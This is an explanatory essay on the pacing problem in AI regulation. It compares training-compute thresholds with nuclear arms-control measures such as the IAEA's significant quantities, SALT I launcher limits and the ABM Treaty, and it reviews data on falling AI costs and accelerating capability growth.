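# Governing AI capabilities that change faster than rules can be revised

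## What does it mean for rules to fall behind a technology?

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Lawyers complained of it over railways in the nineteenth century, and over computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet in the twentieth. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current case. When the United States and the European Union first wrote rules for the most capable AI models, in 2023 and 2024, they had to define which models those were. Both set a threshold based on the amount of arithmetic a developer performs in building a model. That threshold stays the same until somebody changes the law, even as what a developer can build with that much arithmetic changes.

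### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects arguments that legal and ethical oversight is falling further behind technology. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that science and engineering are speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. One of his examples is the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which set stricter requirements for states the further their ozone levels exceeded the national limit. Congress based the tiers of requirements on the limit then in force, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the tiers no longer made sense. Congress could have avoided this problem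 without scientific foresight, because it had itself ordered the reviews that made a change likely.

Sometimes no rule arrives at all. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

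The Collingridge dilemma is older and concerns timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, argued that a technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to steer by the time they are known. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other technologies too.

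Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he preferred decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite the dilemma without going far into his arguments, and that many reduce his advice to this one remedy, ignoring other parts such as keeping several technical options open. Croy objected that nobody can estimate the cost of the remedy in advance. In 1908, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air, so no one could have said how much correctability was worth paying for. This objection has force for machines and infrastructure, but rather less for statutes, because much of the burden of correcting a statute comes from procedures that legislators themselves choose.

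Many inventions require no legal change. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the electric can opener as an example. She is wary of describing law and technology as competitors in a race. She argues that legal problems begin when a technology lets people do something new, and that they take four forms: a law is missing, nobody is sure how an existing rule applies, a rule covers too much or too little, or the reason for a rule has disappeared.

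### A rule has three parts

We can see what falls behind by dividing a rule into three parts. The scope test determines whom or what the rule covers, the duties are what people within its scope must do, and the revision procedure is how someone may change the scope test or the duties.

A hypothetical rule requires anyone who flies a drone heavier than two kilograms to register it and keep it in sight. The transport ministry may amend the rule once every five years, after a public consultation. The ministry based the rule on weight because heavier drones do more damage when they fall and can carry more.

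If batteries improve so much that a 900-gram drone can lift what only a three-kilogram drone could lift before, the scope test becomes outdated. It exempts the drone's owner from registering, even though registration would still be a sensible duty.

Suppose instead that weight is still a good measure of how dangerous a drone is, but drones begin to steer themselves. The rule still covers the right machines, but the duty to keep them in sight now achieves very little because the person watching is no longer the pilot.

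Or suppose the scope test and the duties are both sound when the ministry adopts them, but manufacturers who used to release a new design every ten years now release one every year. The ministry still revises the rule every five years, which was once more than fast enough but now leaves the rule wrong for most of the time it is in force.

A stale revision procedure is probably the worst of these faults, since a quick one would let the ministry repair the scope test and the duties. Revision procedures have also become slower, which administrative lawyers call ossification. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes American agencies that must produce multiple cost-benefit analyses, pass executive review and prepare for lawsuits before they can adopt even routine rules. But faster revision is not enough if the parts of a rule do not fit together. In the ozone case, the agency revised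 the limit as Congress had ordered, and the revision broke the duties that depended on the old limit.

A scope test is over-inclusive when it covers low-risk things and under-inclusive when it misses high-risk ones. The two-kilogram limit can be both. It covers a heavy, slow crop sprayer over an empty field but misses the light machine carrying a heavy load. Lowering the limit would cover the light machine but also many toys, while raising it would exempt the crop sprayer but miss even more dangerous machines. Fixing both problems would require a better measure than weight.

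Precise rules tend to age worst. Dickinson contrasts a posted speed limit with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what a posted limit allows, but somebody has to set the number and revise it when conditions change. Under a ban on unreasonable speed, a court can take new conditions into account case by case. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technologies, including AI, to old and general law instead of chasing them. He also concedes that most drivers prefer the posted limit. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a model is in much the same position, and a rule based on a count of arithmetic operations is about as close to a posted limit as AI law can get.

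### What training compute measures

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on a large amount of data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as one multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train the model, not the number performed per second.

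Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work the sum for one chip, the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week:

312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American executive order of 2023 (since rescinded), would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year, and one of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take roughly 1,000. Chips run below full speed in practice, so the true numbers would be higher. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. Their estimates assume optimistic 2024 rental prices and cover only the final training run.

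Even this simple definition leaves open which training to count. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine the model with further training. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, the compute used for this refinement counts towards the total. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, partly because refinement usually took about 1% as much compute at the time. Yet they also reported that refinement and similar enhancements could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Refinement could therefore make a model much more capable while adding little to its measured compute.

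Capability can also diverge from training compute when algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Better training methods raise it, much as better batteries let a lighter drone lift more.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. A developer can get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on a hard question, without adding to its training compute.

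Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which cheaply gives it much of the larger model's ability. A capable distilled model can fall far below a compute threshold unless the larger model's training compute counts towards its total, and counting it requires complicated accounting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, lists distillation, better algorithms and the shift towards inference compute among the developments that make compute thresholds harder to rely on.

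### Why lawmakers chose it

The strongest argument for using training compute to decide which models a law covers was about timing. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to because the chips are expensive. Test results exist only after training, and the number of users is known only after release. A law that requires a company to guard a model against theft during training has to base its scope on something the company knows by then.

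Training compute is also a single figure that is easy to calculate and that outsiders can check. A firm that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or design. Bommasani and colleagues use a case from New York to explain why outside checks matter. An earlier AI rule there left companies to judge whether it applied to them, and many showed no sign of complying.

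A compute threshold also discouraged evasion, because a developer who cut a training run to stay under it would, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model. A rule that used a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to decide which models it covered would be easier to evade, since a developer might lower the score without making the model much less capable. Because training compute tracks cost, a high threshold also spared university laboratories and small firms.

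These conveniences would count for little if the number had nothing to do with danger. The link came from scaling laws, regularities that researchers had found in experiments: as developers spend more compute on training, a model's loss, which is a measure of its errors, falls in a fairly predictable way. Lower loss had tended to bring more capability. A more capable model offers more to someone who wants to misuse it, and more people come to rely on it. The reasoning therefore ran along a chain:

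training compute → loss → capability → risk

Heim and Koessler grant that each step from compute to risk is only loosely connected to the next, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore proposed using it only as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar view with more reservations. They advised against using training compute alone and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold.

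It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since models below it can now do what only larger ones could before. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because more small firms can afford to cross it. Evidence that models of that size are harmless would be another reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler listed all of these reasons and expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. The original case relies heavily on that expectation, because even a slow legislature has time to revise a filter that becomes less accurate gradually.

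### The contrast with nuclear weapons

People who doubt that AI law can wait often contrast AI with nuclear arms control. In the strongest form of their argument, the amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium a bomb needs depends on physics, which does not change, so diplomats could spend decades on a treaty and its definitions would still hold when inspections began. Slow revision procedures did not matter because what the treaties covered and required hardly went out of date. In AI, the computation needed for a given ability falls as researchers improve their methods, so a definition can be out of date before anyone enforces it.

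Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris, the co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, argue that "nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI" (quoted in Tekla Emborg, *The EU's Pacing Problem*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). This is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If it keeps speeding up progress, even a revision schedule that is fast enough today will be too slow later.

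This claim needs testing, especially its step from the physics of nuclear weapons to the technology. The physics of computer chips has not changed either, although what engineers do with it has, so constant physics alone cannot establish the contrast. For the claim to hold, the things that arms-control treaties counted and limited must have kept their meaning during negotiations, and they must have done so because the technology did not change rather than because the negotiators chose carefully what to count.

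## Did nuclear technology stand still while arms control developed?

The explosive material in nuclear weapons has not changed since 1945, but almost everything built around it has. By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear forces, engineers had produced the hydrogen bomb, the intercontinental missile, the missile submarine and the missile with several warheads. Some nuclear rules relied on counting the material and others on counting the machinery, and the two kinds differed greatly in how well they kept working as the technology changed.

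### The material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight) can sustain one. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) describes how weapons programmes get them. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, so a programme that wants it must raise that share, which is called enrichment. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a reactor, and chemists separate it from the used fuel through reprocessing.

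Enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for plutonium are both hard. Uranium's isotopes behave almost identically, which makes them difficult and expensive to separate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Reprocessing requires a reactor and a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel. Every country with a nuclear arsenal has built it on plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or both.

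Every kind of nuclear bomb requires plutonium or uranium, so arms control inspectors can track these materials without knowing what kind of bomb a government might have in mind. Both materials can be stored for decades, and inspectors can weigh them and compare the result with the operator's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this at civilian nuclear sites around the world.

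### The significant quantity

To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material would matter. It calls this the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 itself. The significant quantity is different from the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. It is also different from the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often confuse the two, as Moore (2025) complains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Inspectors use the significant quantity as a planning target, and try to visit often enough that nobody can remove that much between visits unnoticed.

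The IAEA's significant quantities appear in its first safeguards glossary, from 1980. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces them to a 1967 United Nations document. When the IAEA (2022) revised the glossary, it removed some terms and added others that had come into use over the previous twenty years, but it did not change the significant quantities.

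Cochran and Paine, who worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the IAEA's threshold figures were wrong. If they were right, the threshold's survival for more than half a century is weaker evidence that constant physics makes for stable rules. They called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA had acknowledged that advanced techniques could reduce the amount needed, but treated those techniques as special cases, available only to states that already had nuclear weapons. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known the techniques by the early 1950s, and that enough had since become public for inspectors to assume other countries could use them.

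If they were right, the threshold was too high from the start, and it became harder to defend as knowledge spread. The amount of material a bomb needs depends on the designer's skill as well as on physics. Plutonium is a little like training compute, since better methods get the same result from less of it. But the dispute over plutonium concerned a factor of eight, several decades after the first bomb, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability can fall substantially within months.

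The IAEA also had practical reasons not to change the figures. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. He estimates that adopting the American figure would require the agency to inspect about twice as often. The agency is already short of money, so any change is a political fight among the member states that fund it.

Cochran and Paine give an example of what a lower threshold would do to a factory. They imagine a plant that turns about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year into reactor fuel. Each year about 15 kilograms seem to stay behind in the pipes and machinery, and the operator can measure this residue only to within about 10%. After five years the residue comes to 75 kilograms and the uncertainty to 7.5 kilograms:

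0.10 × (15 kg × 5) = 7.5 kg

This uncertainty is just below the 8-kilogram threshold, so inspectors would only now become seriously concerned. It would exceed a 1-kilogram threshold within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the operator to stop the plant and clean it out. Cochran and Paine considered that worthwhile, but a government that owned such a plant might well disagree.

The age of the significant quantity is rather weak evidence for the fixed-physics argument, because budgets and measuring instruments were a large part of why the number stayed the same. The decision to count material has held up much better. Even if 8 kilograms is far too high, inspectors who use it are still weighing the right substance at the right plants, and the IAEA could correct the number without inventing a new kind of inspection.

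### How long the agreements took

| Year | Weapons | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests and uses the first atomic bombs | |
| 1946 | | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan) |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | |
| 1952 | The United States tests the first hydrogen device | |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union tests an intercontinental missile and launches Sputnik | The IAEA begins work |
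| 1960 | The first American submarine with nuclear missiles goes on patrol | |
| 1962 | | Cuban missile crisis (October) |
| 1963 | | Moscow–Washington hotline (June) and partial test ban (August) |
| 1968 | | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 1970 | The United States deploys missiles with several independently aimed warheads | The Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force |
| 1972 | | The two powers sign the SALT I agreements |

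The Baruch Plan, the most ambitious proposal of the period, was presented to the United Nations by the American delegate Bernard Baruch in June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the mines, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted American disarmament to come first, and the talks failed because neither government trusted the other. The plan would have worked quite well for the hydrogen bomb too, because it controlled materials and plants that the hydrogen bomb also needs.

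The United States proposed the IAEA in 1953, and it took three years of debate to set up. It was a much weaker body, which could inspect but did not own anything. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a larger task in 1968. Countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. This definition has also lasted, partly because it covers nuclear explosives of every design and partly because its cutoff date is fixed.

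Diplomacy moved fastest after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two governments came close to war. Messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive, and within eight months the governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis sped up test ban negotiations that had begun in 1958. Neither agreement relied on a measurement that could become obsolete. But the treaty left underground tests legal, and designers used them to develop smaller warheads, including those that were soon mounted together on a single missile.

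### One missile, many warheads

Nuclear weapons had already changed enormously before any treaty limited them. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and the first American device, in 1952, was several hundred times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Five years later, Sputnik showed that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could in theory carry a warhead to any target on earth (Kaur, 2022, *The MIRVed Missile*). The hydrogen bomb and the long-range rocket defined the later arms race, and both arrived within about twelve years of Hiroshima, long before the first agreement on the size of the American and Soviet arsenals.

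During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had more than 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, according to Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*. The Soviet Union then built missiles quickly. Its intercontinental missile force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in November 1969, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. The American force had not grown since 1967.

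The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. One restricted defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, was meant to last five years and froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos on land and the tubes on submarines from which missiles are fired. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* (Arms Control Association) gives the limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
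|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum if older launchers go | 710 | 950 |

Counting launchers made sense because a silo is large and does not move, so satellites could photograph it and neither government had to admit inspectors. As long as each missile carried one warhead, the number of launchers was also a good indication of how many targets a country could hit.

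The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, broke that link by letting one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. Its Article IV allowed "modernization and replacement" of the missiles it covered, so each country could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with one that carried several.

Putting several warheads on each missile greatly reduced the number of missiles needed to attack an opponent's silos. Planners usually assumed that an attacker would need two warheads to be confident of destroying a protected silo. Attacking the 1,054 American silos would therefore take about 2,100 single-warhead missiles, more than the Soviet Union had. With ten warheads on each missile, about 210 would be enough, and the attacker would have most of its missiles left. American analysts made this calculation in the late 1970s.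 *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) quotes a warning that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90% of the American silo-based force with as few as 210 of its 1,400 missiles.

Warhead totals rose as a result. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin calculate that the United States went from about 5,000 strategic warheads in 1970 to almost 10,000 in 1978 without increasing its planned number of launchers. The Soviet figures come from archives that opened after the Cold War. Podvig's table for 1972, which omits older types, lists 1,293 intercontinental missiles, each with a single warhead. By 1978–79 there were 1,416 missiles, and almost 500 of them together carried more than 3,000 warheads.

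The rise continued. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reproduces the Pentagon's published estimates, which put the Soviet total for missiles and bombers at 5,000 warheads in January 1979 and 7,000 two years later. Norris and Cochran thought these estimates were too low. Over those two years, the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles fell slightly.

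Even a count of warheads would have missed their accuracy, and a warhead threatens a silo only if it lands close by. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s were accurate to 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet tests showed 350 to 400 metres. Podvig concludes that American estimates credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy silos that it barely reached a decade later, in 1991.

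### Did the technology outrun the negotiators?

The United States deployed MIRVs before it agreed to limit launchers, so they are not a typical pacing problem, in which engineers make a unit meaningless after negotiators have agreed on it. Pentagon officials decided to put MIRVs on submarine missiles in November 1965, and the first American land-based missiles with MIRVs entered service in June 1970, almost two years before the two governments signed the Interim Agreement. All the negotiators knew that a launcher could carry several warheads.

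Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that both governments left MIRVs out on purpose. A ban on flight tests would have stopped the technology, and each side could have monitored compliance without inspectors on the other's territory. An official advisory committee told the Nixon administration as much. But the administration wanted MIRVs because they were a cheap way to match the growing Soviet force when Congress was reluctant to pay for new missiles. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. Krepon does not believe him, since the consequences were easy to foresee.

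Speed did matter at two points. The talks were due to open in the autumn of 1968 but began a year late, and the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* reports that the United States used that year to test MIRVs successfully, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. A ban would have been easier to agree before anyone had a working system to give up. The Americans also expected their lead to last longer than it did. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, Nixon and Kissinger "miscalculated the speed" of the Soviet programme, which put its first MIRVs into service in 1974.

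The Interim Agreement may have pushed both countries to build more warheads. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) says that loading each launcher as heavily as possible was the logical response to a limit on launchers. The limit may help to explain why both countries built so many MIRVs, but it cannot explain why the United States invented them, because that decision came four years before the talks.

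The two governments were slow to correct the omission. In 1974 they agreed in outline that each could have at most 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, on land and at sea combined. They wrote a similar limit into the SALT II treaty of 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. Negotiators did not begin to reverse the growth in warheads until the START I treaty of 1991, twenty-one years after the first MIRVs entered service.

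### A clause for technology that did not exist yet

In the other SALT I agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the negotiators tried to deal with future inventions. Each country could defend only two small areas against missiles, and later only one. The negotiators reasoned that a nationwide defence would provoke the rival country into building more missiles to overwhelm it. Article II defined a defensive system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. But physicists were already discussing lasers, which were not on that list.

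The two delegations therefore added Agreed Statement D (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). If somebody created a defence "based on other physical principles" that could replace an interceptor, launcher or radar, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it and agree on them by amending the treaty. Until then, neither could deploy it. This was a clever solution because nobody had to predict what the invention would be.

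It was less clear whether the two countries were allowed to develop and test such a device. Article V banned the development and testing of any defence based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. For years American officials took this to cover new technology. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to find ways of destroying missiles from space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts and prohibited only their deployment.

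The next day Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control adviser who had helped to negotiate the treaty, wrote McFarlane a memorandum that set out both readings. Some government lawyers held that the treaty as a whole restricted the "creation" of new systems to fixed sites on land. Others replied that neither the wording nor the negotiating record required this. The record was awkward for both countries, because in 1972 the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic weapons and the Soviets had resisted them. American lawyers were now using that resistance to justify a looser rule.

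Nitze thought the legal question was ambiguous but the policy question was fairly easy. The administration's planned $26 billion of research and testing over five years was allowed under the traditional reading anyway. The United States was also accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that accusation depended on reading another agreed statement in light of the treaty's general purpose. The United States would weaken its own case if it insisted on the literal meaning of single sentences.

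The dispute lasted for years and helped divide Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at their 1986 Reykjavik summit, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Reykjavik Summit* (1986). The permissive reading remained official American policy until the Clinton administration restored the traditional one, according to Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001).

The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not those against short-range ones, and by then this distinction had also become less clear as short-range systems improved. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (Congressional Research Service) describes how the American and Russian governments tried to define the boundary numerically in 1997. An interceptor slower than 3 kilometres a second would fall outside the treaty, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than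 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Each country would decide for itself whether faster interceptors complied. It had taken twenty-five years to agree on this boundary, and the agreements never entered into force.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, but new physics was not the main reason. Burr's account, written a few months earlier, describes an administration that openly admitted its plans would break the treaty. Those plans included silos in Alaska for interceptor missiles, which the negotiators of 1972 would have recognised. Agreed Statement D had left the two governments arguing about research, but neither ever deployed a defence based on other physical principles. It is hard to say how much credit the clause deserves, because nobody had a laser weapon ready to deploy.

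### Centrifuges and Iraq

Methods of making bomb material also changed, which is the most serious problem for the view that counting material was a permanent solution. The American enrichment plants of the 1940s and 1950s forced uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. They filled some of the largest buildings in the world and used as much electricity as a city. A centrifuge plant instead spins the gas in fast cylinders so that the heavier isotope moves outwards. It uses a few per cent as much electricity and can fit in an ordinary industrial building. This makes it much easier to hide, even though the material it produces is as easy to weigh as before.

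Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors in practice checked the material governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had also been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at the same research centre the IAEA had been visiting.

Iraq was working on centrifuges, but its most advanced enrichment project used giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. The inspectors missed the project because they looked only where the Iraqi government told them to look, not because the technology was new. A country willing to waste electricity could have exploited this weakness in 1970. Centrifuges made it much easier for later governments to exploit.

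The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that widens what a government must declare and where inspectors may go. Britain's protocol (UK government, 2024), for example, requires it to declare the location and output of any uranium mine that supplies a country without nuclear weapons. The model also covers factories that make centrifuge parts and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Its drafters expected the technology to keep changing, so the IAEA's board can amend the lists of activities and equipment on expert advice. Amendments take effect after four months.

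The model protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and each country then had to accept it separately. Well over a hundred have. Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz became public in 2002. Iran applied the protocol for two periods and stopped in 2021.

### Which version of the claim survives?

Nuclear technology kept changing while arms control developed, so negotiators did not have decades of technical stability to work with. Three generations of the largest Soviet missile entered service between SALT I and START I, in 1974, 1979 and 1988, and on Podvig's dates each took three to five years to develop. That is slow compared with AI, but it was much faster than the diplomacy.

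Although nuclear weapons changed, every one has needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both remain hard to make, and no cheaper substitute has appeared. A rule that counts this material can therefore keep working through large changes in bombs and missiles, even if its threshold is wrong by a factor of several. It still has to be revised when the material becomes easier to produce in secret. By contrast, the number of launchers was a good measure of a country's forces only while each missile carried one warhead, and that period was already ending when the talks began.

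This matters for people who want to copy nuclear institutions for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor the training of the most capable models, with access to advanced chips as the reward for cooperation. He makes a reasonable case that chips resemble nuclear material because they are physical, scarce and expensive. Many steps in making chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, the specialised goods on the nuclear export-control lists each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the nuclear regime took decades to build and that an AI version could take as long.

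But his proposal assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing power, and he says that significant improvements in algorithms would make the proposal much less attractive. Inspectors might well be able to count chips as they count plutonium, but they would not have a stable figure for how many chips are dangerous, as they do for plutonium. In that respect a limit on training compute is closer to the limit on launchers, since what each unit can do depends on what engineers have learned to add to it.

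## How fast does AI change, and what does that do to a fixed threshold?

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less training compute. Researchers' estimates of how fast this happens differ widely. Researchers have also measured how fast prices fall and how fast the best models improve. People often cite these rates in arguments about regulation, but neither measures how fast a threshold goes out of date.

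### The price of a given score

Running an AI model at a given level of performance is becoming cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, present measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. They took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on each at different times over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which makes it roughly 13 times lower after a year:

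1 / (1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 13

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Rates vary widely around that average. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but only 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. They also fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and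 the level of performance.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjustment for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half (e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48). Zhu's index follows prices across the market, whereas Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches a score, so both results may well be right. The price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, produced more text per task, and this cancelled out the lower price of text.

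Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into the models' training data hardly changed the models' ranking, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds the size of the measured decline.

All these figures are prices for running models. They matter for regulation because they affect how many people can afford to use a dangerous ability. But prices can fall because chips get cheaper or because companies accept lower profits, and neither changes how many operations it takes to train a model. So even if AI gets 13 times cheaper to run every year, a compute threshold does not necessarily lose its meaning at the same rate.

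### How fast the best models improve

Individual benchmarks are of little use for tracking progress over several years, because models soon answer nearly all the questions correctly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to an Epoch data insight from September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a few days later.

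A model can score highly and still be unable to do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two leading models and four others real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Progress also seems to have sped up. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI compared four measures of ability and found a clear acceleration in several, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. The data came mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

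The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which would make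 it an early form of recursive self-improvement, although people still direct the research.

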